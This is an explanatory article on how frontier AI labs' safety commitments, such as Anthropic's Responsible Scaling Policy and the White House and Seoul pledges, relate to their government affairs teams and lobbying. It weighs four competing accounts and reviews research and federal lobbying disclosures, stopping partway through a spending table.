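# Government affairs teams, safety teams and the safety commitments of frontier AI labs

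## Who writes a lab's safety commitments and who lobbies for it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 most of them have published safety commitments, which are public promises to test their models, build in safeguards, disclose what they find and, in some cases, stop. Over the same period they have built up government affairs teams, which represent them to legislators and officials and argue for and against laws on many of the same subjects. Former employees, lawmakers and the companies disagree about how much the lobbying shapes the promises.

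### Where safety commitments come from

A lab may make a safety commitment on its own initiative or at a government's urging, and a legislature may turn that commitment into a legal duty.

The safety commitments that labs write for themselves are mostly safety frameworks, published documents that tie particular model capabilities to particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, Anthropic originally sorted capabilities into levels, set required protections for each level, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

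One entry in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters on dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security measures for the model itself.

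Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks and found that each set conditions for halting development and a schedule of tests. The three were vaguer about outside accountability. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

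A lab can change or abandon its own safety framework. Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. It dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0, issued in February 2026.

The best-known government-brokered commitments date from July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, has eight items. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-made sound and images, report publicly on significant new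 models, research societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The eight White House commitments do not require a company to stop work on a model, and they provide for no auditor or penalty. Enforcement has been limited to requests. In *Letter to OpenAI* (U.S. Senate, 2024), a group of senators wrote that the public had to be able to trust the company's "fidelity to its public promises" and cited the White House commitments as a step toward that trust.

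The commitments about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When a lab's government affairs team lobbies over the content of such regulations, it is therefore also lobbying over what will replace the lab's own commitments.

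Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured stricter commitments from 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the companies agreed to set up accountable governance and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised to publish safety frameworks. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

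So a lab's own framework is hard to separate from a promise to a government, and some frameworks exist partly because officials wanted them. Britain had already asked for safety policies before its own AI summit in 2023. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists the six companies that provided them: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

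Legislators then borrowed from the frameworks. Williams and Freund count California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules that built on them. Five measures come up again and again in the dispute over lobbying:

- SB 1047 was a California bill, sponsored by state senator Scott Wiener, that would have obliged developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. The legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
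- SB 53 is the narrower California law that followed. It has been in force since January 2026, and under it large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026); it also protects whistleblowers.
- The RAISE Act is New York's counterpart, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after rewriting it to resemble SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.
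- Illinois SB 315 became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, with duties for makers of general-purpose models. Its code of practice, which companies may choose to sign, has a safety and security chapter that spells out how to meet the duties for the riskiest models.

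A company can put its legal duties and its voluntary commitments in different documents. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps the RSP for what it considers its most important measures against catastrophe. It can therefore rewrite the RSP without changing the document it wrote to comply with the law.

### Who drafts a framework and who approves it

Several groups inside a lab work on its safety commitments and lobbying, and they have different jobs. The safety team includes technical and policy researchers who study, test for and reduce the risks of the lab's models. The technical researchers run the tests, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The policy researchers work on what labs and governments should do about the results; Miles Brundage did this work at OpenAI until October 2024. The government affairs team presents the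 company's positions to officials. Lawyers handle litigation and legal duties, and a company may insist that their work is separate. When a reporter asked about subpoenas OpenAI had served on nonprofit critics, the company replied that its legal team, not its policy chief, ran that process.

The chief executive and the board have authority over all of these teams, and Anthropic's written procedure specifies what each decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect directors. The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and receives reports of violations from staff. Anthropic announced in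 October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and then chief technology officer.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess its own models, every three to six months. Subject experts on the staff write the draft, and colleagues criticize it. The same two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

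Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Before joining Anthropic, he had promoted policies of this kind across the industry. He has disclosed that he is married to the company's president. His post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the rewrite and presents the views as his own, not Anthropic's. In a critical review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Karnofsky had advocated the changes and had not been at the company when it made the original commitments.

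The procedure gives Anthropic's government affairs team no formal part in drafting or approving the safety documents. Anthropic says it uses the RSP's recommendations for the whole industry as the "north star" for its public policy work, and if it justifies a risky decision by pointing to its competitors, it must also report what it did to encourage regulation. These provisions describe how the safety policy influences lobbying, but they are weak evidence about whether lobbying influences the safety policy. The policy provides for "comprehensive internal feedback" on Risk Reports without specifying whose, and the chief executive, who approves the safety documents, also decides what the company wants from Congress.

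Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has both made safety commitments for the company and argued for legislation. On November 30, 2026, he announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same month, has a section of proposed principles for legislation next to one on voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic's page on the RSP (2026) still listed the July version as the latest. The company did not need to amend the policy because the text had made clear since April that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit. The chief executive thus made a commitment with large commercial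 consequences outside the RSP's list of triggers.

### OpenAI's policy team from Makanju to Lehane

OpenAI calls its government affairs team Global Affairs, and its website lists the team's announcements separately from those on safety. In 2023 the team was led by Anna Makanju, a lawyer who had spent eight years in the Obama administration, including time as an adviser to Vice President Biden, and had later worked on technology regulation at Facebook. The Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* describes her job as leading OpenAI's "policy and engagement strategy".

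Her work in those years shows what such a team does day to day. In May 2023 she sat behind Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at a Senate hearing where he proposed licenses for companies that develop large language models, an idea he has since backed away from. When OpenAI announced the White House commitments that July, it quoted Makanju, who presented them as a contribution to the laws that policymakers were then considering. On May 29, 2024, she replied to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked how OpenAI was keeping another voluntary promise, an industry accord on deceptive AI content in elections (Makanju, 2024). A government affairs chief may be the person who explains a promise to a senator even if they had little to do with writing it.

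The team grew under Makanju from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 in 2024, with plans for 50 by the end of that year. Its staff worked in Belgium, India, Brazil and other places where governments were debating AI rules. She told the Financial Times that the team was not trying to quash regulation, because OpenAI did not have "a goal of maximising profit", according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to restructure as a for-profit company.

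By then Makanju no longer led the team. In August 2024 OpenAI put Chris Lehane in charge of global policy. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House, helped Airbnb fight local housing rules, and set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to or coordinate with candidates). He had also advised Altman as a consultant in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed him. Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, written for the publication Transformer, is the fullest account of the change and draws on interviews with 18 people. One, a former OpenAI employee who asked to remain anonymous, said the company had moved Makanju to a less prominent role against her will. OpenAI would not discuss personnel. At the time of the change, its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company was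 reorganizing global affairs for a new phase of growth, TechStory reported.

Bourgeois also gave Lapowsky OpenAI's own description of Lehane's job, which is to lead the policy team with the single aim of "making sure AI's disruption works to people's benefit and not at their expense". In practice, she said, this meant being clear about what the company sees, offering solutions and acting with urgency. She added that OpenAI relies on technical input when forming policy positions. That addresses the suspicion that lobbyists work without consulting researchers, but she did not explain who gives the input or whether an objection from the safety team can block a position.

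The record supports a change in the kind of person OpenAI wanted for the job, from Makanju, a former national security official with a reputation for explaining AI to policymakers, to Lehane, a campaign strategist. But it is easy to overstate how much the change of leader mattered. The hiring spree came first, under Makanju. OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane formally took the policy role, and although he was already at the company as vice president of public works, nobody has shown that he set that position. The harshest judgments in Lapowsky's article come from anonymous sources or rivals, and her publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, as the article discloses.

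Lehane has since become chief global affairs officer. He also took over communications after that department's chief left in January 2026, so for most of the year he has run both OpenAI's dealings with governments and its messages to the public. OpenAI has hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, to run communications from December, reporting to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Constantin 2026, *'Most profound shift of our lifetime'*).

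Lehane's own writing from that period reads like campaign literature. In November he published a memo on the 2028 presidential election, summarized in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026). One of its five questions for candidates is about safety and human control, and the others are about taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China. His team has also been hiring for state policy work. According to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Axios, 2026), three recruits took charge of policy in the Northeast, policy in the Southeast, and state work on cyber defense. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which a few large states pass similar laws and so create a national standard without Congress.

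### Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI and Anthropic have to hire their own lobbyists. Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose policy staff do the lobbying, and Meta was dealing with regulators as a social media company long before it had a frontier model. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* draws much the same distinction among the White House signatories, classing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as established tech giants and OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection as AI labs.

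The companies differed in whom they sent to meet President Biden about their safety commitments. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists the chief executives of Anthropic and Inflection, OpenAI's president, Brockman, and the presidents of global affairs at Google and Meta, Kent Walker and Nick Clegg. Google and Meta therefore chose their heads of government affairs to represent their safety commitments, though the list doesn't show who negotiated the text.

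A few months later, when Britain collected safety policies for its summit, Google's came from Google DeepMind. The safety document therefore carries the lab's name, while the lobbying is done in the parent's name. The parent's lobbyists also deal with advertising, privacy and antitrust, and readers of a letter from Google or Meta on an AI bill can rarely tell whether anyone on the safety team saw it before it went out.

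## Four accounts of how lobbying relates to safety commitments

Outsiders seldom see who approved a lab's letter to a legislator, so people who argue about lobbying and safety mostly infer how the company works from the public record. Four accounts recur. In the override account, government affairs teams weaken or contradict what safety teams want. In the extension account, lobbyists turn the safety team's commitments into law. In the capture account, a lab's safety advocacy is a commercial tactic for gaining rules that burden its rivals. In the competition account, neither team matters much, because rivalry between labs and the decisions of top executives drive both the lobbying and the commitments.

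All four accounts have to explain divergence, meaning when a company asks lawmakers for less than it has promised or publicly called for.

### Override: two audiences, two messages

Former OpenAI employees have made this argument most sharply. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Governor Newsom in a letter not to adopt rules that might push AI startups out of California. The letter did not name SB 53, the state safety bill then pending. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, dismissed what the letter said about the bill, and about AI policy more broadly, as "misleading garbage", AI News reported. The bill covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few startups had reason to leave over it.

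The reasoning behind such complaints goes roughly like this. Safety researchers write a lab's commitments for readers who worry about catastrophe, including other researchers, recruits and some officials. Government affairs staff count it a success when a bill fails or a legal duty is narrowed. Almost nobody outside the company can compare the commitments with the lobbying documents while staff are drafting them, and the researchers inside it have no vote on lobbying. The company will therefore promise more than it is willing to let lawmakers require, and when its promises conflict with its lobbying, it will put the lobbying first.

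Sociologists had a theory of this long before AI labs existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and companies keep many formal procedures that barely affect their daily work because society treats such procedures as the mark of a responsible organization. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures work. But a procedure adopted for outsiders often gets in the way of the work, and the obvious remedies have drawbacks. An organization that ignores the procedure loses legitimacy, one that openly admits the gap between procedure and practice discredits itself, and one that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements are unsound.

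Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations in this position let their formal structure diverge from their actual work, which they called decoupling. Managers inspect little, state goals vaguely and leave the work to professionals, and everyone assumes good faith. In their example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schooling, than where customers can inspect the product, as with cars. The safety of a frontier model is closer to schooling, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safeguard prevented. Decoupling also does not require anyone to lie. They thought the confidence that staff display is "in no way fraudulent", because people who have committed themselves to a formal policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things come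 out right.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell argued that researchers had concentrated on the less important kind of decoupling. The familiar kind is a gap between policy and practice, in which a company does not do what its policy requires. They thought a gap between means and ends had become more common, in which the company does what the policy requires but nobody can tell whether this serves the goal. For example, a lab might run every test in its safety framework on schedule without knowing whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Bromley and Powell expected such organizations to grow more complex, reform themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals. Anthropic's nine versions of its RSP in under three years would fit that description, but they would equally fit a company that was learning.

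Decoupling, the separation of policy from practice, explains how an override could happen, but it also weakens the accusation, because policy and practice can diverge without anyone overriding anyone else. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. Firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned, so a lobbyist and a safety researcher who have never spoken can create such a gap.

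To establish an override, a critic needs evidence that the safety team held a position, that the people deciding on the lobbying knew it, and that they acted against it. Brundage's remark about the Lehane letter is informed criticism but not evidence of that kind, because he had left OpenAI ten months before Lehane wrote it.

### Extension: from company policy to statute

One account treats lobbying as the last stage of a lab's safety program. Anthropic describes its influence on other companies as a "race to the top". A lab's promise binds only that lab, but if the lab shows that a safety practice is workable, competitors come under pressure to adopt it and legislators get a tested model to copy. The lab's lobbyists then have good reason to push for a law requiring the practice, since it would hold rivals to a commitment the lab has already made.

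The best evidence for it is that safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to other companies and then into law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the company would prefer a federal standard but that the bill offered "a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored". In the endorsement, Anthropic also asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changes. The current RSP applies the same idea between companies. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at comparable cost.

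OpenAI's version is Lehane's "reverse federalism", which seeks a national standard through similar state laws. It resembles Anthropic's argument less than it seems to, because it calls for uniform rules but leaves open how strict they should be. Several states passing the same weak law would satisfy it as well as if they had all passed a strong one.

That gap matters because a company can have its commitments written into law without accepting any new constraint. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed a former congressional staffer who suspected that large companies want laws that match what they already do, so that they don't have to spend more on compliance. The extension account is persuasive only where a lab has asked for a duty that would require more of it than it already does.

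Anthropic's record on California's bills is ambiguous on that point. Amodei told KQED he thought SB 53 could go further. He also said he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, the previous year's bill, because its precise tests would have been too rigid and gone out of date. A company worried about obsolete rules would hold those views, and so would one that preferred laws it could already satisfy.

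### Capture: bootleggers and Baptists

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a wave of state regulation that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

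Regulatory capture, in the sense Sacks intended, goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms support strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep newcomers out. The AI version adds Bruce Yandle's explanation, from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), of how a company wins public support for such rules. Yandle had joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected industry to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but found that some industry representatives feared he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition, new technology and losses.

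Yandle's example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell illegal liquor, gain a day without legal competitors. Regulators are content because the rule is simple to enforce. Yandle thought companies benefited most from regulation that addressed a real public concern, because the concern provided a justification that they could not decently offer themselves.

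Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the argument to AI in a June 2023 essay for the firm, in a section headed "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). In his telling, the Baptists are sincere but naive believers in AI catastrophe, while the bootleggers are cynics who stand to profit from regulation. He argued that the bootleggers usually win and end up with regulatory capture, protection from competition and a cartel, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

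The capture account has three premises. First, a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. A $10 million bill is 0.1% of sales for a firm earning $10 billion and half of sales for a startup earning $20 million. Second, officials who know little about the technology depend on the companies that build it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) treats this dependence as especially severe in AI, where a few firms hold most of the resources and expertise. Third, public fear makes it easy for politicians to act. The conclusion is that a leading lab gains by raising the alarm and then helping to write the rule. The account best fits Altman's 2023 proposal that developers should need licenses, the kind of rule Stigler himself used as an example.

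In a statement Anthropic published in October 2025, Amodei answered Sacks by noting that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that startups are among its most important customers. He went further during another dispute on X in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare noted that startups dispute that such thresholds protect them.

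Even if the exemption does protect startups, it answers only part of the charge. A frontier lab's strongest competitors are other frontier labs, which all exceed the revenue threshold. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies seeking to put their own practices into law also wanted to force competitors up to the same level. A rule that one lab already satisfies and another does not would have that effect even if startups were exempt.

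The capture account has two problems. First, large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, concedes that the industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to do so in recent decades. Second, the theory it borrows from Yandle involves separate groups with separate motives, whereas Sacks attributes both motives to one company. A bootlegger's profit also does not make Sunday closing a bad law, so to show that SB 53 is a case of capture, Sacks would have to show that the law harms the public, not just that Anthropic benefits from it.

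### Competition: two labs that each lose by pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its main justification was a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all of them dislike the result. Catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does. A lab that slows down while others do not will fall behind, and in Anthropic's view it can then no longer do the safety research that justified its existence. Williams and Freund, who criticized parts of the rewrite, agreed that the problem is real.

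Suppose, for example, that labs A and B have each built a model that needs safeguards they do not yet have. Each can pause until the safeguards are ready, or continue without them. The market is worth 10 units. Labs that make the same choice get 5 each, but if only one pauses, it gets 1 and the other gets 9. Each lab that continues also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, which lowers each lab's payoff by 3 units.

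| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A continues** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by continuing and only 5 by pausing. If B continues, A gets −1 by continuing and −2 by pausing. Continuing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both labs therefore continue and end up with −1, although they would each get 5 if they both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise without lobbyists or indifference to safety, since the payoffs already include all the harm a disaster would do to each lab.

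Continuing wins a lab 4 extra units of market whatever the other lab does, so it is the better choice only if the lab believes that its own model adds less than 4 units of risk to itself. At 5 units, the lab would do better to pause, even if the other lab continued. The argument therefore depends on the lab's own estimate of that risk, and the lab has a commercial interest in a low one. Williams and Freund saw this danger in rules that let a lab proceed when rivals do, because such rules give the lab an incentive to argue that it adds little risk, even when that is false.

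A law that fines labs more than 1 unit for continuing without safeguards would also change the result, because pausing would become the better choice for both and each would end up with 5. A promise by each lab to pause if the other does would work too, provided each could verify what the other was doing. Labs in this dilemma should be eager to lobby for a rule that binds them all.

That is the account's most awkward implication, because labs have also lobbied against bills that would have bound their rivals as well as themselves, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for strong regulation than it had, though they acknowledged the difficult politics. A lab may hold back because it expects the law to spare a foreign competitor, or because it believes it is about to win. But a theory that allows for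 both support and opposition needs to specify in advance which to expect.

Anthropic's November 2026 pause in releasing new advanced models is also awkward for the competition account, whose example implies that no lab will stop alone. Its defenders can reply that holding back a release reduces a lab's sales but doesn't weaken its research position, or that a lab with a comfortable lead can do so without falling behind. Neither reply would explain why a lab stopped developing models while a close rival continued.

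The example treats each lab as a single decision-maker, which is how labs work internally under this account. If a chief executive who controls both the safety framework and the lab's position on a bill softens both in response to a rival's move, an observer might wrongly conclude that the lobbyists had changed the framework.

### What researchers have measured

Academic work on AI lobbying has concentrated on how companies influence policy, so it bears on these accounts only indirectly. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to academics, researchers and people at civil society organizations and think tanks in the United States, the European Union and Britain. They did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer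 asked what AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed each person a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

According to the published abstract by Wei and colleagues, agenda-setting, which means steering policymakers toward some problems and away from others, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Influence over the media and officials' deference to people of high status each came up in seven. These counts show how often interviewees chose each mechanism from a list, not how much it changes policy.

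Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made enough money to need protecting, and the other said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept newcomers out. The first argument has since weakened. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The cost of training has become a bigger obstacle to newcomers.

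Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Sacks does. They include any policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest, so a company that lobbies to make a rule ineffective counts. Under that definition, their interviews support the fear behind the override account more than the charge against Anthropic. Citing earlier reporting, they also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. However, most of their interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at the time.

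More recent studies use documents instead of interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted industry tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common involved framing public debate and evading or reinterpreting existing law. One mechanism, "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without acting as one, is close to how labs behave in the override account.

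But the figures depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles the researchers collected themselves and in 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two annotators, working separately, chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not aim to measure how much capture occurs.

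Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI, and checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

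Their result covers businesses in general, of which frontier labs are a small part, and it draws only on public comments, not private meetings. None of the three research teams studied a lab from the inside, so their findings cannot show whether lobbyists ever altered a safety commitment.

### What each account predicts

A single divergence between a lab's lobbying and its commitments does little to show which account is correct. Labs would ask for less than they promise under both the override and competition accounts, and they would support rules they already follow under both the extension and capture accounts. Distinguishing override from competition requires evidence about the order of events and the people involved, such as whether safety staff objected before the company took its position, or whether a rival moved first. Bills that would impose new burdens on a lab help distinguish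 extension from capture, because a lab that is extending its commitments should still support them, while a lab seeking an advantage should not.

Ahead of the 2026 midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic and a few individuals, including Altman and Andreessen, have together given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center. All four accounts are compatible with that total, but they differ over which candidates a lab should favor and why.

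Each account may fit some companies better than others, and how well it fits a given company may change over time. The table lists each account's predictions for a lab that fits it closely.

| | Override | Extension | Capture | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lobbying positions** | The lab asks for less than its framework promises, and is less supportive of rules in private than in public. | The lab asks lawmakers to require what it already does, and backs some duties that would cost it more. | The lab backs rules that it meets and its rivals do not, and opposes rules that would add to its own costs. | The lab backs rules that bind all its rivals, opposes rules that spare some of them, and shifts as its place in the race changes. |
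| **Outcome of internal disputes** | Government affairs prevails, and safety staff learn of positions late or object without effect. | The safety team's view sets the starting point for lobbying. | Disputes are rare, because safety and commercial staff want the same rule. | The chief executive decides, sometimes against both teams, and cites what rivals are doing. |
| **Who resigns and why** | Safety and policy researchers leave, citing the company's lobbying or its broken promises. | Few safety staff leave over policy. | Staff leave because they think the company exaggerates danger for gain. | Safety staff leave several labs, citing speed and the race more than lobbyists. |
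| **How commitments change** | They weaken to match a position that lobbyists have already taken. | They hold or tighten, and the law catches up with them. | They tighten where rivals lag and loosen where the lab itself would struggle. | They weaken when rivals catch up or refuse to follow, and tighten when rivals do the same or the lab has a clear lead. |
| **Where money goes** | To candidates who oppose rules like those the lab has publicly supported. | To candidates who back rules modeled on safety frameworks, including costly ones. | To candidates who back rules that weigh most on the lab's rivals. | To whichever side offsets a rival's spending, in amounts that rise with it. |

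## What federal lobbying disclosures show and leave out

The four accounts differ over what a lab's lobbyists ask for. The most regular evidence about lobbying in Washington is the quarterly reports that companies must file with Congress. These reports show roughly how much a lab spends and which subjects its lobbyists raise, but not what they ask for.

### How the disclosure system works

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an employee is a lobbyist if they contact members of Congress, their aides or senior executive branch officials more than once to influence policy, and if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their working time for that employer or client over three months. A company must register once it has at least one lobbyist and its lobbying costs pass a small threshold. Employees below the 20 percent share can press an official about a bill without being named on a disclosure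 form.

A lobbying firm that a lab hires registers separately, once for each client. The law firm Akin Gump, for example, is registered to lobby for OpenAI. Seeing all of a lab's federal lobbying therefore requires the lab's own reports and those of every firm it pays. OpenAI's own registration took effect in October 2023 and Anthropic's in March 2024.

Each registrant files a report within 20 days of the end of every quarter. An outside firm reports the income it received from the client, and a company with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. Both are good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000. A company may calculate its expenses using the Act's definitions of lobbying or either of two definitions in the tax code, so two companies' totals may not cover quite the same activities.

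After the section on money, the report has a page for each general issue area, chosen from a list of codes such as CPI for the computer industry and DEF for defense. On each page the filer describes the specific issues, with bill numbers where feasible, and names the chambers and agencies contacted and the lobbyists who worked on them. New lobbyists must disclose any senior government posts they recently held. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that Benjamin Merkel, a new member of its team, had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025.

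Congress wrote the Act to tell the public who paid lobbyists are and how extensive their efforts are, and the form covers little else. It has no line for whether a lobbyist supported or opposed a bill, which official they met, or how much was spent on each issue. Anthropic, for example, has publicly backed strict limits on sales of advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has fought them, yet both companies listed export controls for the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

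Critics sometimes fill in the lobbying position that disclosures leave out. *Sam Altman*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence, describes the $1.02 million that OpenAI spent on lobbying that quarter as an effort to "stymie regulation". The amount comes from a disclosure, but the purpose is the group's inference.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

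The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Alphabet | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | none | | | |
| First half of 2024 | 0.80 | 0.25 | | | |
| Second half of 2024 | 0.96 | 0.47 | | | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 8.0 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 5.8 | | |
| Q3 2025 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 5.8 | | |
| Q4 2025 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 6.7 | | |
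| *All of 2025* | *2.99* | *3.13* | *26.3* | *13.1* | *4.9* |
| Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.97 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2026 | 7.5 with Anthropic and Nvidia, on a wider count | see OpenAI | 5.9 | | see OpenAI |

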